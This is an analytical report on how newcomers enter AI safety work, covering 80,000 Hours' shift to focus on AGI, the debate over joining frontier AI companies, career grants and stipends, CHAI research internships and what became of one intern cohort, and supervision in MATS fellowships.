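80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to research careers in many other areas. In 2025 it decided to put its new effort into the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that the organisation thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that laws and norms for it were not yet in place, and that few people were working on the risks. Trying to cover everything had also left it with too few staff to cover AI safety well.

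It originally wrote "AGI by 2030". Early in 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than the years before 2030. The later date slightly weakens the case for urgency, but it makes little difference to someone deciding whether to start a four-year doctorate.

The advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so the change affected calls less than it did articles and podcasts. They still talk to people who want to work on the organisation's other main problems, but set a higher bar for them. 80,000 Hours also became more selective about which jobs outside AI it lists on its job board. It acknowledged that other causes would suffer and that its strategy might not work.

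A caller who is undecided between AI and, say, global health is therefore talking to an adviser whose employer has already chosen AI. 80,000 Hours referred people with other interests to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. High Impact Professionals, which helps people already in work to change career, reported more than 50 moves into high-impact careers in 2025, with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and many volunteers. It also runs a directory of more than 4,500 professionals for about 290 organisations. Its totals are not specific to AI safety, so they don't show whether a small, cheap service would do as well at finding researchers.

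### Whether to send people to frontier AI companies

The advising page lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the places where former callers work. These companies build the systems that their safety researchers worry about. An adviser who helps someone get a job there may strengthen the safety team or help the company move faster, and could easily do both.

In its 2025 strategy, 80,000 Hours gives work at an AI company as an example of a role in which someone could accidentally do a lot of harm, and says people in such roles need to keep their aim of doing good firmly in view. Part of the case for taking such a job anyway is that safety staff can study models outsiders have not seen, and can object to a decision before the company carries it out. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, written for 80,000 Hours in autumn 2026, argues that the companies need more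 staff who will speak up. He thinks many employees can be persuaded by a good argument, and that competition for talent forces companies to care about their reputations.

Yoshua Bengio (2026) argues the opposite in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He helped found modern deep learning, and addressed his October letter to researchers he had trained or who had learned from his work. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. He also rejects the companies' reasons for hurrying, which are that China must not get there first and that no rival would use the technology as responsibly.

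Part of Bengio's argument is psychological. He writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, on colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and were keeping their heads down. If that is common, newcomers who plan to raise objections inside a company may find it harder to do so after a few years there. Bengio has an interest in the matter, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter invites readers to join it or groups like it. His funding does not come from the companies, though. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work.

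Some people have already moved from AI companies to non-profits. Joe Benton was about to join METR when he wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), where he explains that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. A move like his keeps a trained safety researcher in the field, but the company loses someone who might have objected from within.

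80,000 Hours has moved partway towards the critics' position. In another piece that autumn, Wiblin asked everyone at an AI company to reconsider whether their current job was still their best chance to do good, and to move if it was not. He argued that helping to make models more capable looked worse than before, that purely commercial work needed their help less and less, and that there were new opportunities outside the companies. He and Bengio largely agree about those jobs. They disagree about people who work on safety. Bengio asks them to leave, while Wiblin would often have them stay if they are willing to make trouble.

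The disagreement is about how much insiders at AI companies can change, and there is little evidence either way. Wiblin thinks efforts to hold the companies to account have achieved an impressive amount for the little work put into them, but he credits journalists and campaigners as well as staff, so his assessment does not show how much insiders achieved. Resignation letters come from people who had decided that staying was not worth it, while those who quietly got a dangerous release delayed may be unable to talk about it.

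Beginners also face a different decision from the experienced staff whom Bengio addresses. Beginners have less influence to lose by staying out, but they need someone to train them, and some of the best-placed mentors work at these companies. An adviser could reasonably suggest a university group or a non-profit first, if one has room.

The dispute also affects what counts as a successful placement. Kenton interned at the institute Bengio founded and now works at Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours presents the whole path as a success, while a reader persuaded by Bengio might see the internship as a success but have doubts about the job.

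## Grants and stipends for people entering the field

An advice call is free, but following the advice can mean several months without a salary while, for example, a physicist learns machine learning or a software engineer tries a first research project. Some funders give newcomers money directly to cover their living costs. Others fund programmes that pass part of the money on as stipends, or cover the running costs of organisations that advise and train people.

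### Grants to individuals

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds people at any career stage who want to work on reducing catastrophic risks. It will pay for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration, according to its *Career development and transition funding*. One of its examples is a recent physics PhD who spends six months on a self-taught machine learning curriculum and interpretability projects.

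Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget, a CV and academic transcripts. Coefficient's staff aim to decide within six weeks, sometimes after a brief video interview or advice from outsiders. They look for serious engagement with the risks and a reasonably detailed plan, even if it is unlikely to work out. Applicants are not required to send a work sample or a reference, which helps people who do not yet have a mentor. Recipients must report any other income and, if they are studying, changes to their enrolment, and Coefficient may then adjust the grant. The listed conditions do not include a paper or final report.

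BlueDot, a training organisation, offers Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000. The first 84 grants totalled $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. Applicants show recent work, set milestones and explain how their plan could reduce catastrophic risk. BlueDot interviews selected applicants and may consult an expert or a reference. Recipients must work on the transition full time, send weekly updates, attend check-ins and write a final report. If they find a full-time job early, they return the unspent money.

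BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's or a doctorate, because it thinks most people have a more direct route into the field, but Coefficient lists both among its examples of what it may fund. Coefficient accepts applicants from any country, while BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries, including China and India.

For smaller needs, BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* offer up to $20,000 for time, living costs or computing, and BlueDot decides in about five days. The average grant is about $3,200, which is enough for a short project but hardly enough for a change of career. Both BlueDot programmes also fund work on biological threats, so their totals overstate their spending on AI safety.

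In May 2026 Coefficient began evaluating its applications jointly with BlueDot, while keeping the final decision. It expected the arrangement to last several weeks. Sharing the work may speed up evaluation, but an applicant whom one organisation's reviewers underrate is less likely to get an independent review from the other.

The evidence that these grants change careers is mainly success stories. Coefficient describes four past recipients. One, Alexandra Souly, left a software job at Microsoft, used the grant for a master's degree in machine learning, interned at CHAI and then joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Another, Bryce Cai, received money for living costs while he moved into technical AI safety, but dropped that plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship that led to a job. He estimates that without the grant his move would have taken several months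 longer, which is easier to believe than a claim that he would never have entered the field.

Coefficient tries not to pay for what would happen anyway, and may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent funding elsewhere. This avoids some unnecessary grants, but an applicant with no other funder might still have moved into the field by living on savings or studying in the evenings.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

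For nine years, many people with small or unusual projects applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was about $43,000, though recipients included organisations as well as individuals.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers made grants part time and spent most of their working hours on research, policy or running organisations. One manager described comparing each application with an imagined "breakeven" grant that was only just worth making. If a project cost five times as much, the manager asked whether it would do more good than five breakeven grants. This method depends heavily on the manager's judgement.

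The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, explains that other funders had entered the field and that the managers had other valuable work to do. Some of the grants he most wanted to make, including some to individuals, were also legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Over time he came to consider only grants that the charity could easily handle.

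About $2.8 million of the remaining money was set to go to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and donors choose which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. The platform expected to pay out $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

The other $0.9 million or so was for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and takes applications at any time. Parikh wanted to preserve a place where people could apply without an introduction. But the new fund starts with only about $1 million, and EA Funds argues that the field already has many ways to find and train people and too few organisations to employ them. Someone seeking money for six months of study may therefore be a lower priority than someone founding an organisation. EA Funds also warns that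 applicants who wait too long for an answer may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead.

### What stipends change

In a paid fellowship, the programme raises the money and mentors choose the fellows, so a newcomer who gets a place receives a stipend without having to persuade a funder. In return, the fellow spends about three months on research.

MATS offered a stipend of $15,000 for its 12-week programme in summer 2026. It advertised $5,000 a month for the autumn and $6,400 a month for winter 2027, plus housing, meals and travel. The computing budget rose much faster, from $12,000 for the whole summer programme to as much as $16,000 a month on the winter's technical tracks, more than twice the monthly stipend.

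The best evidence on whether the pay matters is several years old. After its summer 2023 programme, which paid $40 an hour, MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have taken part without pay.

The survey covers only alumni, who could all take part at the pay on offer, so it probably overstates the share of suitable people who would work unpaid. Suppose 200 people are good enough for a programme, but half of them have children or debts and cannot afford to leave their jobs for $40 an hour. The other 100 attend, and 35 of them later say they would have come unpaid. The survey result is 35%, but the share of all 200 is 17.5%, because nobody who needed more than $40 an hour would have come for free.

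MATS recognised this problem, and also that alumni, unlike applicants, knew how useful the programme had been. It still cut the rate to $30 an hour, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni, and calculated that the saving paid for about 18 more places in a cohort of 63. That seems a reasonable trade-off, though the remaining 15% may have included people with well-paid alternatives, such as experienced engineers. MATS heard of one person who did not apply because of the lower stipend, and there were probably others, since people who don't apply rarely explain why.

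The survey gives some reason to think that a moderate stipend cut would lose few of the people who already come. It cannot show how many new people a higher stipend would attract. MATS could learn more by randomly offering similar applicants different amounts, or by surveying people who abandoned an application.

### Who pays for advice and training

Core funding pays for staff, offices and events, and the sums are much larger. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient over two years, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence. Kairos runs SPAR, the part-time online fellowship, and supports university AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* describes an earlier grant of $886,285.

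Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time of the announcement, and it planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. The money will pay for research managers at SPAR, more in-person workshops, an incubator for new organisations and a shared database of promising candidates. Kairos cites its own review of where past participants now work. Its announcement sets no target for how many people should enter the field.

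Coefficient Giving has published more about how it chose some other recipients. In one call for proposals from organisations that promote effective careers and giving, it received 474 applications, examined 111 more closely and awarded about $13.1 million to 28 organisations. Staff modelled the social return on each grant and estimated an average of roughly 5,500 times the money spent, though they called this estimate early and uncertain. Another Coefficient fund, which specialises in catastrophic risks, also funds career advice on AI risk.

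80,000 Hours depends heavily on Coefficient. *Our donors*, published by 80,000 Hours, puts all donations up to January 2026 at about £45 million. It lists Coefficient as the only donor of more than £20 million, and the next largest gave between £1 million and £2 million. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, listed 13 grants to 80,000 Hours totalling $39.4 million, the last of them for marketing in 2025. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is £30 million, or two-thirds of all donations. The true share is probably higher, because the list is unlikely to include all of Coefficient's more recent gifts.

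Open Philanthropy once tried to limit 80,000 Hours' dependence on its funding. In 2017 it planned to cap its support for the following year at the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors. By late 2023, 80,000 Hours had funding from Open Philanthropy for 80% of its general budget for nine months, and was asking other donors for the remaining $1.2 million.

MATS depends even more on Coefficient and its main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The cash gifts listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* for 2025 total $20.9 million, of which about $20.0 million (96%) came through Coefficient or from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.

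Most of this money stays with the organisations as salaries and running costs. BlueDot is unusual in giving substantial grants to newcomers itself. 80,000 Hours had a separate grantmaking budget in 2023, and in 2024 it offered small career grants, for things like conference travel or a course, as prizes for people who referred others to its advisers. Its advisers mainly help by telling callers about funders, as they did for Zac Kenton. The Charity Commission's *80,000 Hours Foundation* records that the charity makes grants to organisations, but this may just mean that it passes donations to the company that runs the programmes.

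### The cost of one additional researcher

A programme's cost per researcher is best measured as its cost per participant divided by the share of participants who enter the field because of the programme. If 100 people take part and 30 of them enter the field because of it, the cost per researcher is the total cost divided by 30, or about 3.3 times the cost per participant.

Ryan Kidd, raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. This marginal cost leaves out much of what MATS would spend anyway. Dividing the $20.9 million that MATS received in 2025 by its roughly 200 fellows a year gives a cruder average of about $104,000, which is probably too high because some of the money was likely meant for expansion.

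| Share who enter because of the programme | Cost per additional researcher at $40,800 a fellow | Cost per additional researcher at $104,000 a fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $408,000 | $1,040,000 |
| 30% | $136,000 | $347,000 |
| 60% | $68,000 | $173,000 |

The share affects the cost of an additional researcher more than the choice between marginal and average cost does. Lowering the share from 60% to 10% multiplies the cost by six, while switching from marginal to average cost multiplies it by about two and a half. At a 30% share and the marginal cost, an additional researcher costs slightly less than $140,000, the starting point for senior salaries at Kairos. Most funders would probably accept that price for someone who stays in the field for years.

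Nobody has measured what share of fellows work on AI safety because of MATS. Kidd reports that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, and dividing by that figure would give only $51,000, but it would also credit MATS with people who would have entered the field anyway. Asked what they would otherwise have done in winter 2023–24, 24% of fellows said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one. Some of them might have given up later, but their answers suggest that 60% is optimistic.

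The lower cost is also out of date for some fellows. Twelve weeks at the maximum computing budget for winter 2027 would cost about $44,000 for computing alone, more than Kidd's figure for all costs. Neither column includes the mentors' unpaid time or what other organisations spent on the same person earlier.

However, the calculation leaves out the benefit of speed. MATS sees its main aim as getting talented people into the field as fast as possible, including people who would have got there eventually. A fellowship that brings someone in a year early adds a year of research, but the calculation counts only additional researchers.

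The same calculation works for individual grants. BlueDot's average grant is $63,000, so if 30% of recipients entered the field only because of the grant, each additional person would cost $210,000. BlueDot asks whether a grant would make a person's move quicker, more ambitious or more likely, and does not require proof that the move would be impossible without it.

### Whether a few funders decide what newcomers work on

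Funders can indirectly influence which topics newcomers work on. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS explained that the number of fellows it could take depended on its funding, which depended partly on how much funders liked that round's mentors. When a mentor has fewer places, fewer newcomers learn that mentor's kind of research. Kairos thanked Coefficient for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Those plans put more weight on people who can manage projects and build organisations, because Kairos now considers them scarcer than researchers.

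The funder's opinions can also affect how success is measured. 80,000 Hours has cited an Open Philanthropy survey that asked people in the field what had influenced their careers. In one version of the results, Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents whose careers it judged more valuable. An advice organisation would score higher on that measure if it sent people into work the funder already favoured.

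The funders may still be right, and the organisations might have made the same choices with other donors. When a critic asked in 2023 why anyone should support 80,000 Hours if Open Philanthropy would keep paying for it, staff replied that they had cared about long-term risks for several years before Open Philanthropy's first grant. Funders naturally look for organisations that agree with them, but an organisation with different views about which research matters would still find it harder to get started.

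Coefficient Giving has responded to its reliance on one main donor mainly by bringing in others. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the organization's new name reflects its work with many donors, and that it more than doubled the money it directed from sources other than its main one. Having more donors makes the field less vulnerable if one family stops giving, but it does less to widen the range of opinion when the same staff advise the new donors.

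Individual grants can give newcomers more freedom. Coefficient will consider doctoral students who already have funding if that funding restricts what they may study, and it let Cai abandon his plan when a better one appeared. Lightcone Commons takes a different approach by letting donors follow evaluators who disagree with one another. This may have less effect if the evaluators and applicants mostly know each other. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement said that many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people handing out the money.

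New money may soon reduce Coefficient's share. Parikh writes that funders are working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Many of these donors will have made their money from the companies whose systems the newcomers are meant to examine. MATS reports little direct support from the companies so far. It values the computing and software access it received from Google in November 2025 and OpenAI in March 2026 at $220,000, about 1% of the cash donations it received in 2025.

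## Research internships at university labs

A research internship at a university provides money and supervision for three or four months, usually for a single project, whereas a grant can pay for six months of study but doesn't come with a supervisor. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, has taken interns since 2017 and has published the names and projects of many of them.

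### Applying and finding a mentor

CHAI asks applicants for a background in mathematics and computer science. Machine learning research experience helps a great deal but is not required. Undergraduates, doctoral students and professional software engineers can apply, and they send a CV, a transcript and either a research proposal or a cover letter. Most interns start without a project in mind, so CHAI uses the letter to match them with a mentor who has one.

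*CHAI internship applications are open (due Nov 13)* (2023) explains how CHAI chooses interns. Staff first assess motivation, research potential, grades and programming ability. Applicants who pass this stage take an online programming test. Mentors then interview the applicants they would like to work with and make their own offers, and anyone with several offers can choose among them. An applicant therefore needs only one interested mentor, but a strong applicant may miss out if no mentor that year works on a suitable topic. CHAI did not ask for letters of reference in that round, so people who had never worked with a researcher could apply more easily than they can to OpenAI's fellowship.

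The process is slow. People who applied by 13 November 2023 could expect an offer in February and would typically start in April or May.

The latest round closed on 5 October 2025. Its terms were the same as in 2023, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*. Internships last 12 to 16 weeks and pay $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 remotely. Sixteen weeks in Berkeley therefore pays about $18,400.

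Most of the mentors are early in their careers. A recent list from CHAI names ten, including at least six doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers, but no professors. Neel Nanda, a former CHAI intern who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, thinks newcomers should look for mentors at about this level. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that prominent researchers get more requests than they can answer, while someone who joined his team six months ago has more time and can still teach a beginner a lot.

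Some of the ten clearly work on AI safety, such as Ben Plaut, who trains systems to notice when a situation is unfamiliar and act cautiously. Others work on subjects some way from it. Sidhika Balachandar studies missing and biased data in health care, and Jonathan Stray studies how search engines and social media affect their users. Counting every CHAI intern as a new safety researcher would therefore give too high a figure.

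### From project to paper

Interns spend most of their time on the project, and CHAI (2020) also invited them to weekly seminars and its annual workshop. One intern, Oliver Daniels-Koch, had just graduated from Brandeis University when he spent a summer working with the doctoral student Rachel Freedman. They studied reward models, which learn from people's judgements how to score an AI system's behaviour. Their project dealt with how to learn from several people whose expertise differs by subject. According to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), their paper won a prize at a workshop on machine learning safety. Another intern, Pavel Czempin, has since worked with Freedman on estimating how expert each person is, according to CHAI's *Our People*. A lab can therefore continue a line of research even though each intern leaves after a few months.

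The usual goal is a workshop paper, which is shorter than a full conference paper and easier to get accepted. In 2020 CHAI told applicants only that a project might lead to a paper. The 2026 listing says that most projects lead to first-author workshop papers, but it gives no figures and carries a note that an AI system wrote the text. The claim is plausible but too weakly supported to rely on.

Nanda observes that people find out within days or weeks whether an experiment was well designed, but may need months to find out whether the project was worth doing. An intern who stays for a few months therefore gets plenty of practice at running experiments but perhaps one lesson in choosing a project, so the mentor has to supply most of the judgement about what to work on. Nanda also says that in interpretability, working out which question to ask often takes more than half of a project. If that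 took nine weeks of a 16-week internship, the intern would have seven left to test the answer and write it up.

Some projects take much longer. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts joined CHAI in 2021 to work on the theory of reward learning with Adam Gleave, a doctoral student, and Joar Skalse, a visiting collaborator. The three published a paper on the subject at a leading conference in 2023, with Russell and another co-author. It deals with the problem that a system that watches people may be unable to tell which goals they have, because different goals can explain the same behaviour. An intern who applied for a doctorate in the autumn of 2021 could not have listed it as a published paper.

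Interns also leave with a mentor who can write a reference, and with a better idea of whether they like research. Matthew Rahtz, an early intern, said in CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) that he left with a very different view of which research was valuable. Such a change in view is hard to get from a reading list, though CHAI had an obvious reason to publish a favorable comment.

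### What became of the 2021 cohort

The pandemic forced CHAI to supervise remotely, which also let it take more people from abroad. It had eight interns in the summer of 2020, all remote. CHAI (2021) announced sixteen interns and collaborators, its largest group until then. Twelve came from universities outside the United States. Graduate students mentored the group, and Gleave alone worked with six of its members.

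Five of the sixteen have a known position as of December 2026.

| Name | After the internship | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic, then independent research | Leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind |
| Erik Jenner | Doctoral study at CHAI | Safety researcher at Google DeepMind |
| Joe Benton | Doctorate at Oxford, then Anthropic | Left Anthropic in 2026 to join METR |
| Michelle Li | Two years at Waymo, a self-driving car company | Doctoral student at Berkeley |
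| Pavel Czempin | Doctoral study, and a second CHAI internship | Doctoral student at the University of Southern California |

The first three have held AI safety jobs, and the two doctoral students work on related subjects. Such records go out of date quickly. MATS's *Joe Benton* still lists him at Anthropic, and CHAI still lists Jenner as a student, although he moved to Google DeepMind in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*.

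Another five did safety work after 2021, but the tally does not include their current jobs. Thomas Woodside managed a training programme for the Center for AI Safety, which 63 students completed, according to his *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. The bibliographic database dblp lists Lauro Langosco as a co-author of a 2024 survey of open problems in making language models safe. Farrugia-Roberts and Skalse published their paper on reward learning, and Yawen Duan co-authored research that found a simple way to beat superhuman Go programs. A search for Langosco's current job found nothing. The current jobs of the other four, and of the remaining six members of the cohort, were not checked.

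Of the sixteen, five were traced, one was not found and ten were not checked. None is known to have left the field, but this is weak evidence because eleven are unaccounted for. If the three in AI safety jobs count and the two doctoral students do not, the true share who stayed in the field could be anything from 19% to 88%. The five are also unlikely to be typical, since people who stay are easier to find through fellowships and research groups. The result depends on the date of the tally too. One in 2023 would have found Li at a self-driving car company and might have recorded a departure.

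Even a complete tally would not show what effect the internship had. At least six of the sixteen had already worked on AI safety, organised a reading group about it or helped to lead an effective altruism group. CHAI chose them partly for their motivation, so a large selection effect is likely. Applicants who reached the mentor interviews but received no offer would make a good comparison group, because they had also passed the review and the programming test.

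### Neel Nanda's year of internships

Nanda first read about AI safety at about 14, after Harry Potter fan fiction led him to effective altruism. He found the arguments reasonable but did nothing about them for years. By the time he finished his mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, he had interned at two trading firms and had a job offer from one of them, Jane Street. The pandemic had made his other plan, a master's degree, less attractive.

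His advice call with 80,000 Hours left him rather annoyed, because the adviser kept telling him to work on AI safety. He now thinks the adviser was right, but says the introductions after the call were the most useful part. He couldn't see the point of some of the field's earlier research, which was highly mathematical. The people he met through the introductions did work that made sense to him, in jobs he could imagine having. He also realised that he could try the field for a year and leave if he hated it.

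He did three internships that year. 80,000 Hours helped him find one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. At DeepMind he studied how to learn from unreliable labels. At CHAI his mentor was Daniel Filan, a doctoral student, and their project examined whether the parts of a neural network fall into clusters, which might make the network easier to understand.

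Nanda didn't much enjoy any of the three internships. The research topics did not suit him, and working through the pandemic made things worse. But he learned enough about the field to conclude that the problem was real and that he could do something useful about it. In its warmer career story, 80,000 Hours says the internships helped him see himself as a safety researcher in the long term. Both accounts can be true, but his own is more helpful to an unhappy intern who is wondering whether to leave the field.

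Chris Olah then offered Nanda a job at Anthropic in mechanistic interpretability, and he fell in love with the research. He left after a few months to work independently, which went well, although he thinks he was lucky and does not recommend it to everyone. He was about to join DeepMind when he recorded an interview with his former mentor for Filan's podcast, AXRP (2023). A few months after he joined, the team's leader stepped down and Nanda took over. By 2025 he had mentored about 50 people, and he says in *About Me* that he now mentors mainly through MATS.

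It is impossible to say how much of this is due to CHAI. Its project was the closest of the three to his later work, but he describes the Anthropic offer as luck and does not trace it to any one internship. If CHAI had rejected him, he would still have had the other two. The year as a whole probably mattered much more, since he had a job in finance waiting. He also credits much of his success to joining a tiny field just before it grew, which someone starting in 2026 can't repeat.

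### From intern to doctoral student

A good internship can provide the workshop paper and the academic reference that top doctoral programmes look for. It also lets a lab see how someone works before committing to supervise them for several years.

The backgrounds of CHAI's own students suggest that the route is common. CHAI's staff page lists 20 doctoral students, and four of them (Jenner, Li, Johannes Treutlein and Julian Yocum) were interns there first. All four are among the ten who started in autumn 2022 or later. Yocum is now on the list of mentors.

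The internship may not have been decisive, though. Yocum studied at MIT under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had done his doctorate at CHAI and could presumably recommend him to former colleagues. Li had done two years of research at Waymo. People who intern at CHAI are also more likely to apply there, so their 40% share of the intake is weak evidence of an intern's chance of admission. Other interns already had doctoral places when they arrived. When the 2021 cohort started, Skalse and three others were doctoral students, and Benton was about to begin at Oxford.

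Nanda has no doctorate and jokes that skipping one was the most important thing he did, but he thinks a doctorate can be a good place to learn to set a research agenda because students have so much freedom. He also thinks students should feel able to leave when a better research job comes up, and he persuaded one, Josh Engels, to leave a few years early and join his team. Jenner moved to Google DeepMind about two and a half years after he started at Berkeley.

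He also warns that famous supervisors are often the worst, because they have no time, and tells applicants to ask a supervisor's students in private what they get from the relationship. An intern can see this first-hand for three months before committing to a doctorate.

### What a lab gains and gives up

A mentor who spends two hours a week with an intern spends 24 to 32 hours over an internship of 12 to 16 weeks. If Gleave had mentored all six of his people in 2021 at once at that rate, he would have spent 12 hours a week on mentoring during his own doctorate. Paying ten interns in Berkeley for 16 weeks costs about $184,000, not including computing or staff.

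In return, the mentor gets help with research that might otherwise wait. One intern, Qingyuan Lu, worked with three doctoral students, including Scott Emmons, on a benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. The benchmark is probably StrongREJECT, which MATS's *Scott Emmons* lists among Emmons's main achievements. Not every project is worth the effort, and when an intern leaves with the code half finished, the mentor has to finish it or accept that the time was wasted.

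Doctoral students also get practice at managing people, which they might not otherwise get until much later in an academic career. Filan is now a research manager at MATS, and Gleave founded a research non-profit, FAR.AI. Jenner went from intern to mentor at CHAI, and his forum profile, *Erik Jenner*, shows that he posted the centre's 2023 call for applications. The field is short of managers, so this practice may be one of the internship's more valuable effects. But Gleave, Filan, Emmons and Michael Dennis, who together mentored most of the 2021 cohort, have all left CHAI, and the centre has had to find new mentors.

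### Other hosts, and who can take a place

Other academic labs also offer internships but publish less about their terms and results. Zac Kenton interned at Mila in Montreal before he joined Google DeepMind. Ben Bucknall interned at the Krueger AI Safety Lab in Cambridge and is now a doctoral student at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Ben Bucknall*. He has also advised the UK's AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Benjamin Bucknall*. David Krueger has since become a professor in Montreal and a member of Mila, and internships that depend on one professor can end at a university when that professor moves.

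Some university internships are in policy. CHAI (2024) recruited students to turn policy goals into technical requirements and to explain technical concerns to policymakers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has run a similar programme, in which one student analysed China's proposals for governing AI. Another student said in CSET's *Bridging the Gap* that she would never have thought policy and computer science went together. This suggests the programme reached someone who was not already heading for the field, although it does not show that she changed career.

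Programmes outside universities now compete with university labs for many of the same people. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* describes one near Harvard and MIT, and *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* (2026) gives the latest terms for MATS.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Housing and meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, in Berkeley | 12–16 weeks | $5,000 a month | Not in the listed terms |
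| CHAI, remote | 12–16 weeks | $3,500 a month | Not in the listed terms |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | 9 weeks | $10,000 in total | Weekday meals, and housing for people from elsewhere |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Both |

CHAI's monthly pay is close to that of the Boston programme, but its interns must find housing in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. MATS pays more and covers housing. CHAI's main advantages are its longer internships and its closeness to a doctoral programme.

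The Center for AI Safety calls its internship unpaid but gives interns a stipend of $9,000 to $19,200, according to its *Research Engineer Intern (Fall 2025)*. For autumn 2026, it sought doctoral students or researchers who had already co-authored a paper, preferably at a leading conference, according to *Research Engineer Intern (Fall 2026)*. CHAI is the more realistic choice for someone with no publications.

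But CHAI has few places. Its largest group had sixteen interns, while a MATS cohort has about 120 fellows. CHAI accepts applicants from any country but prefers them to come to Berkeley, and most foreigners need a visa to do so. Those who cannot get one, or cannot leave home, can work remotely, as the whole 2021 cohort did. Remote interns miss the conversations around the office and earn about $5,500 less over 16 weeks, though what they save on Berkeley rent may make up the difference.

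## Mentored fellowships: selection and supervision

A doctoral student who takes on an intern has to choose the person, plan the project, notice when the work is stuck and keep the intern motivated, often with little experience of managing anyone. Mentored fellowships divide this job between mentors and paid staff. Mentors decide what is worth studying and criticise the results, while staff handle applications, housing, desks, computing and much of the week-to-week supervision. This lets a researcher who can spare only an hour or two a week take on a newcomer, and one organisation can arrange it for a hundred researchers at a time.

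### Supervision at MATS

MATS fellows can expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages between meetings, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Fellows work in streams, which are built around the research agenda of one or more mentors and vary widely. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that works on theory, two or three hours of meetings a week are not uncommon, and fellows spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors set the direction and fellows decide on the tactics.

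One large stream pools mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. Dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. That is long enough for them to discover that some projects cannot work.

The hour a week is a minimum. In winter 2023–24, fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them and an average of three, so a few mentors must have given much more. Others gave less, and one fellow with a remote mentor described a single meeting of 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end, and almost no help by message.

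Research managers fill some of these gaps by meeting most fellows every week to discuss plans, obstacles and deadlines. The role grew out of the support staff MATS introduced in winter 2022–23, partly so that fellows could discuss problems with someone who wasn't evaluating them. Fellows have good reason to hide problems from a mentor whose opinion affects whether they can stay on.

In autumn 2023 MATS tried more structured support with one mentor's fellows. Every week a staff member asked each fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing they needed and what feedback they had for the mentor, then wrote the mentor a report. The mentor said the reports provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS made research management its main form of support.

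Much of the managers' work concerns morale. Fellows credited their managers with settling team conflicts, getting them to start tasks they had been putting off and giving emotional support. One fellow realised during these conversations that they were almost always short of sleep. One drawback is that a manager who reports to the mentor is less separate from the evaluation than the original support staff were, even if the fellow agrees to what the manager passes on.

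The median fellow that winter thought research management had increased what they accomplished by 10%. The median estimate of productive hours gained was 10 over ten weeks, or one hour a week, which is only 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The two estimates may differ because better planning made the other hours more useful, or because both questions are hard to answer.

MATS fellows work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, though the programme allows remote participation case by case. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the others named their peers. If peers matter nearly as much as mentors, remote fellows miss much of the benefit.

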